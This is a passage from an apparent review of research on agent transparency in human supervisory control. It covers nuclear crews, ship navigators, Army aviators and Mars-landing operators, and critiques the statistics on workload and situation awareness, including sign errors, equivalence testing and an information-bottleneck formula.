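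The operator's task probably explains some of this variation. An operator steering a swarm between buildings needs to know whether the drones at the edge will hit a wall, and an ellipse may hide a drone that is about to. Those drones rarely matter when she is choosing a site for the whole group. A display could show the summary first and individual drones on request, but she would then have to know when to request them.

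### Separating disclosure from design

Aggregation both reduces clutter and changes what the operator can learn. Researchers could separate these effects by testing all four combinations of showing or hiding the individual drones and showing or hiding the group summary. If the summary helped even with the individual drones on the screen, the benefit would come from the information in it. If hiding the drones helped even without a summary, at least part of the benefit would come from reduced clutter.

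Some experiments deliberately combine such changes. *Utility of Functional Transparency and Usability in UAV Supervisory Control Interface Design* (Zhang, Feltner and colleagues, 2021) compared an interface modelled on an existing drone control station with an enhanced one that was both more transparent and easier to use. This is a sensible way to find out whether a redesign is worth buying, but it cannot show whether the added information or the new layout would help operators on its own.

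Features that have little to do with transparency can also affect awareness and workload. Ernst et al. cite a 2017 meta-analysis of 27 papers on interfaces for managing drone swarms, which found that tailoring the interface to the user and mission and giving the swarm more autonomy both seemed to improve awareness and workload. If a new interface introduces either of these along with explanations, the explanations may get credit for improvements that mostly came from the other change.

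A clearer example comes from an experiment with delayed communications, also in the review by Roundtree and colleagues. The delay made a swarm harder to control because operators saw only where the drones had been. When they were also shown each drone's predicted position 20 seconds ahead, they performed as well as operators with no delay.

The predictions added marks to the screen without simplifying it, so less clutter cannot explain the improvement. It is also clear why they would help, since they replaced information that the delay had made out of date. But the improvement was in controlling the swarm, which an operator could do by following the predicted positions without understanding why the swarm was turning. That operator would have little information to rely on if the predictions failed.

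## Professional operators in control rooms, on ships and in cockpits

Most participants in the experiments so far were students who had learned the task that day. People who supervise agents for a living may have years of training, which could make a transparency display more or less useful to them. Experienced operators can often tell what a machine is doing from how the plant behaves, so the display may add little to what they know. But they may also get more out of an agent's stated reason than students would, because they know enough to notice when it is wrong.

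Experiments with nuclear crews, ship navigators and Army aviators give some idea of what happens in practice, although each group used a different kind of display for a different job.

### Making hidden automation visible

Operators of a nuclear power plant already work with a lot of automation that runs out of sight. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list the main types in one of the simulators they study:

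- Interlocks block actions in situations where they would be unsafe.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within its set operating values, and protections do the same for values that are critical to safety.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

When an operator tries to start a pump and nothing happens, the pump may have failed, or an interlock may have blocked it because a valve is closed. She should call a technician if the pump has failed and open the valve if the interlock has blocked it, but the pump's symbol may look the same in both cases. A mark beside the symbol to show that an interlock is active would save her from having to diagnose the problem.

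*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports two experiments that tested transparency for this kind of automation with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that the results appear to validate the benefits of transparency for human performance. This is good evidence that professionals can use such information, but better performance does not prove that the crews' situation awareness improved.

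An earlier paper makes the first experiment look weaker. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two experiments, probably the same two, in which licensed operators had to handle two types of automation malfunction in a full-scale nuclear simulator. One interface gave them only implicit information about what the automation was doing, and the other added explicit graphical and verbal feedback. The feedback had a clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together only in the second experiment, though the results of the first pointed to specific changes in the design.

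If these are the same experiments, the researchers first treated one of them as a null result and later counted it as evidence for transparency. A new analysis could justify the change, and Jamieson and Skraaning describe reanalysing other experiments from the same laboratory to check old results and extract new ones. Still, the second experiment is safer to rely on. If the researchers made the changes suggested by the first experiment, the sequence also suggests that how a display presents information can determine whether it helps at all.

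*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down and that contributed to two fatal crashes. It cites emails between the function's developers and the regulator as evidence that Boeing intended the function to be invisible to pilots. The crashes illustrate why operators might need to see automation that normally works without their involvement, although we can't infer from them how much a better display would have helped.

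### An unfamiliar agent in charge of the plant

The automation in Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment was closer to the agents in the Army's studies. It took control of the plant and carried out its procedures, while dedicated displays showed the crew what it was doing. The benefits from the first two experiments did not reappear. The researchers advise caution in applying the transparency principle to agents, even though it seems to work for individual components.

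In a talk, Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2009 experiment that is very probably this one. The automation brought the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power and did basic monitoring while systems worked normally. The operators stepped in to support it when something failed. They had never worked with automation that took active control of a whole plant.

The dedicated displays may have been part of the problem. An operator reading about the agent's next step on one screen cannot watch a pressure trend on another, whereas a mark beside a pump appears where she is already looking. The literature review by van de Merwe and colleagues also found that results varied with how far designers had integrated the added information into operators' main displays. But the third experiment also gave both the automation and the crew different jobs. To test whether the separate displays were to blame,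 researchers would have to keep the same agent and show its next action beside the component it is about to operate.

Unfamiliarity could explain the result just as well. A licensed operator has known for years what an interlock does and why it exists, so she only needs to learn that one is active. She has no such experience with an agent that runs the whole plant. When it reports that it is waiting for a condition to be met before starting a pump, she may not know whether that is normal, how long it should wait, or what it will do if the condition is never met. She may therefore need more information from the display than she would after months of practice with the agent.

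The crews may also have had little to gain. People who supervise highly automated systems can fall "out of the loop", losing track of the process and struggling to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for such cases by looking for lost situation awareness and poor task performance, and checked the candidates using video, simulator logs and interviews. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the operators seemed to be in the loop. After experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

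The agent displays may have had little effect because the crews already kept track of the plant without them. Crew members, unlike a student working alone, can warn each other about things one of them has missed. If so, the null result reflects how well the crews coped more than the quality of the displays. This explanation is uncertain because the 2009 experiment also varied the staffing arrangements, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios, any of which could have made an effect of transparency harder to detect.

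### Navigators and a ship that avoids collisions by itself

The ship navigators' task was more like the students' choice between Plan A and Plan B, because they judged one situation at a time. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. The 16 traffic situations had two levels of complexity. The system had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input parameters.

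The researchers had good reason to think navigators needed this information. For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out how they avoid collisions and what a supervisor would need to know. He then developed the display in workshops with five navigators. Many of the student experiments lack this step, which makes it harder to tell whether their probes covered anything an operator needs.

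In a hypothetical case, a ferry is crossing from the right and a fishing boat lies ahead. A basic display shows that the system will turn right in two minutes. A fuller display marks the ferry as the vessel the system is giving way to, and shows the course and speed the system has assumed for it. An experienced navigator could probably guess the reason for the turn with only these two vessels around, but with eight, several reasons might fit, and she would have to examine more of the traffic to find the right one.

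The results fit this account. Greater transparency improved situation awareness, while complex traffic generally reduced it. But transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on level 2 questions, which concern comprehension. Navigators who were shown the system's reasoning understood it well even in complex traffic, presumably because they no longer had to work it out from the ships' positions.

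As with the squad robot, part of that gain may come from display-dependent probes. The navigators who saw the reasons may have understood the system better but been no better at noticing its mistakes. A stronger test would give the system a wrong input, such as a false speed for the ferry, and count how many navigators noticed that the planned turn was unsafe.

Transparency did not raise the navigators' workload. This null result is more convincing than most because the workload measure did detect an effect of complex traffic in the same experiment. It could still have missed a small effect of transparency.

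The navigators needed more time to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning, whereas students using the Recommender were faster with the full calculation than with final scores alone. The difference may come from their tasks. The students had to judge whether the advice was right, and the displayed sums saved them some of that work. A navigator can understand that the ship will turn right without knowing why, so reading the reasons adds time to that task. The reasons may save her time later, when she has to decide whether to let the ship turn, but the experiment measured how long navigators took to understand the plan. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful when applying the principle to time-critical tasks.

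Operators could also learn how a system reaches its recommendations before they start work. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified collision-avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. In their first experiment, some participants learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid used. They followed its advice more and performed better than the others. Such instructions add nothing to the screen, so they cannot slow anyone down during the task. However, a navigator would still need a display to see which ship the system currently treats as a collision risk.

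### Aviators with automation that offers help or imposes it

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 rated US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The study comes from the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which is separate from the Army Research Laboratory that developed the SAT model.

The aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator. They pressed buttons to put out warning lights, tuned a radio when they heard their callsign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and balanced the fuel in two tanks. A program estimated their workload from the combination of jobs they faced. When the estimate rose above a limit, the program picked a job for automation to take over, and when the estimate fell too low, it picked one to hand back to the aviator.

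The experiment varied how changes were handed over and whether the display was transparent. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the program made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change, while the opaque display had only the switches. The panel also let aviators adjust to some extent how the program made its decisions, so it gave them some control as well as information.

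Each aviator spent ten minutes in each of the four conditions, in varying order, and answered SAGAT probes during that time. The table gives averages, and higher performance scores are better.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGAT perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SAGAT comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
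| SAGAT projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Pupil widening from baseline | 10.0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |

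Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and reduced situation awareness. They recommend that Army aircraft use opaque displays with voluntary handover by default and offer transparency mainly in training or on request. The averages they report do not support this case against transparency.

### Why the workload finding seems to be backwards

The workload claim is based on a joint test of ten measures, including ratings, pupil size, heart-rate variability and task scores (p = 0.002). The researchers first used principal components analysis to replace these related measures with a smaller number of weighted combinations, then tested those combinations.

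As in the first squad robot experiment, a significant joint test shows only that the pattern of scores differed, not which display was harder to use. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. If a component gives two measures weights of +0.6 and +0.4, then −0.6 and −0.4 describe the data equally well, but switching the signs reverses which display has the higher score. Vogl and colleagues had scored every measure so that a higher number meant more workload, and they read the combined result the same way, even though its sign could have been reversed.

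After correction for multiple comparisons, the displays differed significantly on only two of the ten measures, and aviators did better with the transparent display on both. Averaged over the two kinds of handover, their multitasking efficiency was 0.80 with the transparent display and 0.63 with the opaque one, and their warning-light scores were 67 and 65. Vogl and colleagues, however, describe both measures as having got worse.

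The likely cause is a change of sign. The researchers reversed the performance scores so that high numbers would mean high workload, which turned 0.80 into −0.80 and 0.63 into −0.63. The opaque display's score of −0.63 is then the higher number, and a reader who forgets the reversal will take that display for the better one.

The more direct measures of workload show no significant difference between the displays. The average NASA-TLX score was 61.0 with the transparent display and 61.4 with the opaque one, and the ratings that aviators gave every 30 seconds averaged 5.3 and 5.2. Their pupils widened less with the transparent display, which would suggest less effort, but that difference was not significant after correction. Heart-rate variability did not differ significantly either. The transparent display may have increased workload by too little to detect with 24 people, but there is no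 sign of the large increase that Vogl and colleagues describe.

Handover had no significant overall effect on workload in the joint test (p = 0.205), but its interaction with transparency was significant (p = 0.006). After correction, the interaction was not significant for any single measure, so its practical meaning is unclear.

The higher performance scores also call for some caution. The researchers set the automation to score about 80% on most jobs, so if the scores include periods when it was in control, they partly measure how much work aviators left to it. Radio scores were much higher with voluntary than forced handover (69 compared with 44), the strongest effect of handover on any workload measure. In the transparent voluntary condition they reached 76.7, close to what the automation would have achieved alone, so some aviators may have let it run the radio.

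### Better projection and weaker comprehension

Vogl and colleagues make the same kind of error about awareness when they report that the opaque display produced better comprehension and projection. Aviators did score higher on comprehension with the opaque display (0.78, against 0.70 with the transparent one), but they scored much higher on projection with the transparent display (0.63, against about 0.29 with the opaque one). Both differences were significant.

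Vogl and colleagues also calculated a weighted score that distinguished the two displays. The opaque display scored higher, which they interpreted as better projection. But projection had a negative weight, so a higher score goes with worse projection. Elsewhere they say transparency supports projection, which agrees with the averages.

The effect of the display depended on the kind of handover. With forced handover, the transparent display raised the projection score by 0.51 and lowered comprehension by 0.13. With voluntary handover, the changes were 0.18 and 0.03. This makes sense for projection, because a pilot who cannot refuse a handover needs advance warning more, and she can get it by watching the estimated workload approach the limit. A pilot who starts the handover herself can anticipate it without the display.

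The size of the projection gain is doubtful, though. Scores in the opaque forced condition averaged 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.41, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Almost every aviator must therefore have scored either 0 or 1. Five perfect scores and 19 zeros would produce exactly these figures. The other three conditions had much smaller spreads, which suggests that aviators there answered more questions or could earn partial credit. If the questions differed between conditions, some of the gap in projection may come from their difficulty rather than the display.

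The content of the questions also matters. The published example of a comprehension question is which jobs had been automated during the previous round. The example for projection is how many seconds remain until the next workload rating, and these ratings came every 30 seconds. A correct answer to the projection question shows that an aviator has kept track of the experiment's routine, but doesn't show that they can anticipate trouble in flight.

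That comprehension question may explain the clearest effect of handover. Aviators scored 0.84 on comprehension with voluntary handover and 0.64 with forced handover. An aviator who moved the switch herself will probably remember which job she handed over. Knowing this is useful, because an aviator who doesn't know she has the radio back will miss calls, but it is narrower than understanding the whole situation. Voluntary handover also had a drawback that is missing from the recommendation. Perception scores were significantly lower with it (0.56 compared with 0.64), perhaps because aviators were busy deciding what to automate.

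The self-ratings, however, did not differ significantly between the displays or between the kinds of handover on any of the three parts of SART (demand on attention, spare attention and understanding). Average ratings of understanding were almost identical for the two displays. As in the helicopter experiment by Roth and colleagues, the aviators do not seem to have noticed changes in their awareness that the probes detected.

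### Where the aviators looked

Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that a separate panel takes attention from the main task. With the transparent display, aviators looked back at the joystick task and the fuel tanks significantly less often. Vogl and colleagues treat frequent returns as a sign of good awareness, so they count the drop against the panel. But the aviators' scores on both tasks did not change detectably. They may have looked at the panel when they had attention to spare, or needed fewer checks because they knew what the automation was about to do. The same shift of gaze might hurt performance more in a busier cockpit.

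The researchers also used gaze to measure trust, assuming that people spend less time watching a task they trust the automation to do. The type of handover had a significant effect on the trust measures when tested together (p = 0.002), but transparency did not (p = 0.098). Of the individual measures, only the time aviators spent watching the fuel task while it was automated differed significantly, at about 26% with forced handover and 13% with voluntary handover.

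Vogl and colleagues interpret the lower figure as better calibrated trust, but it could equally reflect complacency. The automation was right only about 80% of the time, so aviators had good reason to monitor it. To show calibration, the researchers would need to know whether aviators monitored the automation more closely when it performed badly. Trust questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly with transparency or handover.

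### Whether the student results carry over

None of these experiments tested students and professionals on the same display. The nuclear crews' results may differ from the students' because of the crews' training, or because the crews worked as a team, in a realistic control room, with a kind of agent that no student had used.

The professionals' area of expertise also matters. The aviators had flown for thousands of hours, but their task was to put out lights and balance tanks on a desktop screen, using automation they had learned that day, much as a student would. The nuclear operators knew their plant very well but had little familiarity with the agent. Only the navigators used their professional knowledge to judge an agent in a realistic version of their own job, with a display that researchers had built around that knowledge. Their results are also the closest to the favourable student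 results, with better awareness and no measured increase in workload.

This suggests that the student findings are most likely to apply to professionals when an operator judges one proposal or situation at a time and already understands the terms used in the agent's explanations. Support for applying them to an agent that runs a whole process for hours is much weaker. The squad robot's operators also did more monitoring than deciding, and their gains were modest and uneven.

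Research on a related question, how much to automate, suggests that laboratory findings may not hold at work. A widely used model predicts that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but harms awareness and makes failures harder to handle. Jamieson and Skraaning compared this prediction with two experiments on automated procedures in nuclear simulators and four studies of professionals in other fields, and the results did not follow the expected pattern. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the same two researchers question whether existing data are suitable for design decisions in complex workplaces.

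The evidence from professionals also has weaknesses. In the first of the two nuclear experiments, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no detected effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The published test statistic is consistent with a comparison of about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed the harm that the model predicts. Studies of professionals often have small samples because a plant or an air force can spare only a few people. An experiment with 130 students may estimate an effect precisely, but for the wrong population. Testing a handful of crews avoids that problem but can detect only large effects.

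Testing novices and professional operators on the same task would help. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, already does this in a research programme, although it studies levels of automation and not transparency. The navigators' experiment would be a good one to repeat with students who have learned the collision rules. If the students benefited as much from the displayed reasons as the navigators did, researchers could refine the display with students and save the navigators for a final test. If only the navigators benefited, the earlier student experiments may have underestimated how much an explanation helps someone who can check it.

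## Experiments in which transparency added workload or time

The navigators took longer to understand the system's plans when they could see its reasons, but their workload ratings did not rise. In three other experiments, people reported higher workload with the fuller display. Their tasks were classifying targets from a fighter aircraft, supervising a ground robot and approving a landing on Mars. The benefits of the fuller display varied a good deal across these three experiments.

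### Fighter pilots with an aid that shows its sensor data

In 2014, researchers had fighter pilots test an automated aid for classifying targets, using three displays. The first gave only text about the object. The second added the aid's suggestion of what the object was. The third also graphed the sensor values behind the suggestion and the uncertain historical values that went with them.

Pilots classified the most objects correctly with the third display and trusted it most, but they also reported a slightly higher workload with it. They took longer to decide with the second and third displays than with text alone.

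At least part of that delay came from adding an aid rather than from making it transparent, because pilots were already slower with the bare suggestion than with the text display, which had no agent. A pilot has to decide whether she agrees with a suggestion, and that takes time even if the aid shows none of its evidence. The rise in workload is easier to attribute to the sensor graph, because pilots reported it only for the display that included the graph.

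The pilots were no more confident in their decisions with the third display, although more of those decisions were right. They generally expected that, after longer training, such an aid would help them decide better, faster and with more confidence. This is only their opinion, but it is plausible because an unfamiliar graph takes longer to read than a familiar one. The delay and the added workload may therefore be partly due to the pilots' unfamiliarity with the display. Only an experiment over many sessions could show whether they are.

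### A robot that sends longer messages

In 2020, Guznov, Lyons and colleagues tested a ground robot that sent text messages to its human supervisor. They varied how much information the messages contained and whether the wording used "we" statements to present the robot and supervisor as a team. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe what is very probably the same experiment. The shorter messages covered what the robot perceived and did, as in "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". The longer ones added the purpose, "in order to avoid a collision", but this made no detectable difference to situation awareness.

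NASA-TLX scores rose with the longer messages, mainly because of the physical demand scale. This is strange, because reading a few more words takes little physical effort. The researchers suggest that participants experienced the additional reading as physical demand, but then one would expect scores for mental demand or time pressure to rise at least as clearly.

Another possible explanation is that participants had to take control of the robot more often in one condition, which would have given them more to do with their hands. The result could also be a false positive. Testing six independent scales at the 5% level gives about a 26% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing has changed. The scales are not fully independent, so the true chance is probably lower, but it is high enough that a rise on the scale least likely to change needs replication.

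Guznov and colleagues themselves report both benefits and limitations of transparency. The "we" statements did not help and may have done harm.

### Showing the inputs before a Mars landing

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports the clearest case of added work that was worthwhile. Participants played the commander of a craft orbiting Mars and had to approve or abort a probe's landing. An "AI Mission Computer" planned the trajectory, and six charts described it, including its heating, acceleration and landing confidence. Participants made a first decision, saw whether the computer recommended landing, and then made a final decision, all without a time limit.

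One third of the participants saw only the charts. The others first saw the conditions the computer had used to plan the trajectory: the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry into the atmosphere. Half of these people also answered a question about each condition. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 90 people each time. The computer's recommendation was always right in the first run and right 60% of the time in the second, where it failed in a particular kind of weather.

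When the computer was always right, people who saw the conditions made better first decisions, agreeing with it about 80–95% of the time compared with 60–85% for the others. But in their final decisions, all groups agreed with the computer about 90% of the time, because people without the information changed their minds once they saw the recommendation. Deferring to the computer took less effort than understanding the situation and worked just as well.

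In the second run, the advice was wrong in four out of ten missions. Participants agreed with less of the wrong advice when they knew the conditions (p = 0.0006), although they still accepted roughly 40% of it. They also reported more effort and mental demand. Srivastava and colleagues give F values for these ratings but no p values. If the tests had the same degrees of freedom as the study's other analyses, the p values would be about 0.03 for effort and 0.002 for mental demand. Participants' ratings of their frustration and performance did not change significantly.

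The paper describes this added burden as an increase in cognitive workload in one place and as not "much added workload" in another. Participants who saw the conditions had to read them and also judge whether they were safe enough for a landing, which the other participants did not have to do. They then learned the computer's own judgement of the conditions, which was correct in both runs even when its recommendation was wrong. If the computer judged the conditions risky and then recommended landing, the commander had a strong hint that something was wrong. Some of the protection against bad advice may have come from this hint and not from seeing the conditions themselves.

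A second manipulation suggests that making people work harder is not enough to reduce their agreement with wrong advice. Half of the participants had to mark each of the six trajectory charts as "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe", to make sure they thought about it. They tended to report more mental demand, effort and frustration, but did not agree with wrong advice significantly less often (p = 0.12). The computer's errors depended on the weather, and only the participants who saw the conditions had the weather report.

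Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the information improved "shared situation awareness", which they measured as agreement between the participant's first decision and the computer's. They acknowledge having no direct measure of awareness for people who did not see the conditions. They did show that people resisted bad advice better, but with more effort.

### A formula for the trade-off

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) proposes a mathematical way for designers to predict which added information will help and which will only add work. It treats an explanation as a way of sorting situations into groups.

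Suppose a robot crosses a grid in which some squares are worth more to it than others, and a display colours the squares to show the operator which ones it prefers. If every square has its own colour, the operator can learn the robot's preferences exactly, but she has a lot to take in. If the whole grid is one colour, she has nothing to take in and learns nothing. The information bottleneck, a method from information theory, looks for the colouring that maximises

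*I*(*Y*;*Z*) − *βI*(*X*;*Z*).

Here *X* is the square, *Y* is its value to the robot and *Z* is its colour on the display. The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits of information the colour gives about the value. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The second term, complexity, is the number of bits the colour gives about which square it is. The constant *β* sets how heavily complexity is penalised. For a busy operator, a designer would choose a higher *β* and get a coarser picture.

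Informativeness treats all confusions alike, but mistaking a good square for a slightly better one does less harm than mistaking it for a terrible one. In their experiments, Sanneman and colleagues therefore measured distortion instead, which is the average squared error of the best possible guess at a square's value from its colour. The table shows the distortion for a hypothetical grid of four equally likely squares, worth 0.9, 0.7, −0.7 and −0.9.

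| Colouring | Complexity | Distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One colour for all four squares | 0 bits | 0.65 |
| One colour for the two good squares, another for the two bad ones | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| One colour for 0.9 and −0.9, another for 0.7 and −0.7 | 1 bit | 0.65 |
| A different colour for each square | 2 bits | 0 |

The two colourings in the middle are equally complex, but the operator can learn almost everything she needs from one and nothing about which squares are good from the other. On this account, a display that draws the wrong distinctions can add workload without adding understanding. Going from the good two-colour version to four colours doubles the complexity and adds almost no useful information.

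Sanneman and colleagues tested two predictions, that people understand less as explanations become more distorted and that their workload rises as explanations become more complex. They ran two online experiments, one with grids and one with a chart whose colours had values, and analysed data from 45 people in each. Participants saw explanations that divided the grid or chart into one to eight regions. Some explanations, such as vertical strips, deliberately had little to do with the values, so that complexity and distortion could vary separately. Participants then ranked features by importance, chose the best path and completed the NASA-TLX. The table shows the correlations.

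| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid with values that fall with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours with smoothly changing values | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours with values that jump | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

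The researchers found a significant link between complexity and workload in only one of the four tasks when they analyzed each task separately. Because each person had completed both versions of a task, they also combined the versions in a model that allows for some people giving higher ratings than others. In that analysis, complexity had a significant effect on workload in both experiments.

The strong correlations between distortion and understanding are less impressive than they look, because distortion measures how well a perfect reader could work out the values from the display, and the ranking score measures how well actual people did. As with display-dependent probes, people can hardly answer correctly if the display doesn't show the differences they are asked about. The prediction about workload could more easily have failed, but the evidence for it is weaker.

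The formula also leaves out the work that an explanation saves. Complexity always counts against a display, so the formula favours showing less unless the addition is informative enough. But the students who saw only the Recommender's final scores reported more work than those who also saw the calculation. A fuller formula would need a third term for what the operator still has to infer. An explanation could save little work in the grid task, because participants only had to understand the robot's preferences and never had to check whether they were right.

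### What an unchanged rating rules out

Most transparency experiments find no significant change in workload, and papers often report this as no added workload. *The Journey or the Destination* (2024), for example, reports that a transparent robot kept people's trust more stable "without increasing subjective workload". Such a result is reassuring only if the experiment could have detected an increase large enough to matter.

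The first squad robot experiment shows how large that can be. Boyce and colleagues predicted that workload would rise with transparency, found no significant rise, and concluded that workload had not increased. The average NASA-TLX score was 38.1 in the status group (standard deviation 18.5) and 41.4 in the prediction group (standard deviation 15.9), with 15 people in each. The difference is 3.3 points, and its standard error is

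√(18.5²/15 + 15.9²/15) ≈ 6.3.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference, which is about 2.05 standard errors either side for two groups of this size, runs from about −10 to +16 points. The data are therefore compatible with a display that lowered workload by about 10 points, made no difference, or raised it by about 16 points, which is about two fifths of the status group's average.

The NASA-TLX test that Boyce and colleagues report (p = 0.752) is even weaker evidence that transparency added no workload. It tests whether the pattern across the six scales differed between groups. If the prediction group had scored 20 points higher on every scale, the pattern would have been the same and the test would not have detected the difference.

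An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. If they are not, the assumption is not rejected, but a small or noisy experiment would fail to reject almost any assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter. The researcher first sets the smallest such difference, say 5 points, and may claim equivalence only if the data contradict the assumption that the true difference is at least that large.

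She runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one against an increase of 5 points or more and one against a decrease of 5 points or more. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. For the squad robot, the interval runs from about −7 to +14, so the displays fail the test. They would also fail with a limit of 10 points. Testing only for increases would not change either result, because the upper end of the interval exceeds both limits.

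The results of the two kinds of test can also conflict in the other direction. In a very large experiment, a fuller display might raise workload by 2 points, with a 90% interval from 1 to 3. That increase is statistically significant, but the displays are equivalent for anyone who does not care about differences below 5 points.

Demonstrating equivalence takes many more people than most of these experiments had. With ratings as variable as those for the squad robot, researchers would need about 200 people per display for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a 5-point limit, even if the displays truly imposed the same workload. If each person used both displays and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.8, just over 40 people in total would be enough. The 5-point limit is arbitrary, and researchers should justify their own before they see the data, for instance by finding out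 how large a rise in NASA-TLX scores goes with worse performance on the same job.

### Costs that do not reach the questionnaire

Even a precise null result on the NASA-TLX would show only that the work did not feel harder. Operators can keep their effort constant by doing less of something else. Suppose an operator watches gauges continuously, and a new display adds ten seconds of explanations to read each minute. She is as busy as before, so she gives the same rating, but she now watches the gauges for only 50 seconds a minute and is more likely to miss a fault that shows briefly.

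Something similar may have happened in the third nuclear experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson, in which an agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. The operators reported no difference in workload. But according to van de Merwe and colleagues, they detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often when they had the displays. The displays may have made some checks unnecessary, but the drop in detected deviations is harder to excuse because noticing them is part of the crew's job.

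Eye movements can reveal a shift of this kind before performance suffers. With the squad robot, participants' fixations became longer as the display became more transparent. Researchers could test whether longer fixations harm performance by placing small faults at unpredictable moments and comparing how many faults operators miss just after a new explanation appears with how many they miss at other times.

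### When a slower answer is a better one

Time differs from workload because operators may deliberately spend more of it. Stowers and colleagues found slower responses and better decisions with the same display, so a designer has to decide whether the better decisions justify the delay. Suppose a fuller display adds four seconds to each of 100 decisions and prevents five wrong ones. The operator spends an extra 400 seconds, or 80 for each error prevented. That is worthwhile if an error sends a truck down a road where it will get stuck for hours. The display is no use if she has to answer within ten seconds and the explanation makes her miss the deadline. The commanders in the Mars experiment had no deadline, so the extra reading could add to their effort but could not make them miss a landing.

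Researchers can compare response times for right and wrong advice to tell whether operators are checking the agent's reasons or only reading them. Operators who check should slow down most when the reasons conflict with something they know, and they should reject more of that advice. Operators who slow down equally on all advice and decide no better are probably only reading.

The delay itself could also improve decisions, because people who have to wait may reconsider the problem. Researchers could test this by giving a second group the basic display and making them wait as long as the first group takes with the full one. If the second group improved just as much, the extra time would explain the improvement better than the displayed reasons, and a pause before the "accept" button would be a simpler remedy than a transparency display.

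## What the systematic reviews found

Most of the experiments are small and several have conflicting results, so researchers have reviewed many of them together. Some wrote narrative reviews, describing each result and looking for a pattern. These reviews cover situation awareness but give little idea of how large the effects are. Others ran meta-analyses, which convert the results to a common scale and average them, but these estimate effect sizes mainly for trust and performance.

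### Three reviews of five studies each

In the 2017 report for Australia's defence department, Bhaskara counted five studies, described in seven publications, all from the Army Research Laboratory and its collaborators. Bhaskara sensibly treated two papers by Mercado and colleagues as a single study. But the report has no methods section, so readers cannot tell how thorough the search was.

Bhaskara concluded that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance and that transparency did not seem to affect workload ratings. The exception was two papers by Wright and colleagues on an agent that advised on a convoy's route, in which some of the added information made performance worse.

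Bhaskara suggests that too much transparency may overwhelm operators, but this is hard to reconcile with the workload ratings, which did not rise. Added detail can also harm performance if it is ambiguous, because an operator may stop trying to interpret it and accept the agent's advice, which would take less effort. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, so the report could describe that result but not establish a trend.

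Two further reviews followed in 2020, and van de Merwe and colleagues summarise both. The review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, again of five experiments, found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use agents accurately and possible evidence that it improves situation awareness. Participants' pupils widened in one experiment, a possible sign of increased workload. More transparency did not consistently improve performance.

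Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson also reviewed five experiments and judged the evidence for the models behind transparency displays incomplete or inconclusive, partly because researchers had interpreted the SAT levels differently. Two of the five experiments were also in the other review, so the two reviews covered eight in total.

### From 1,714 records to 17 studies

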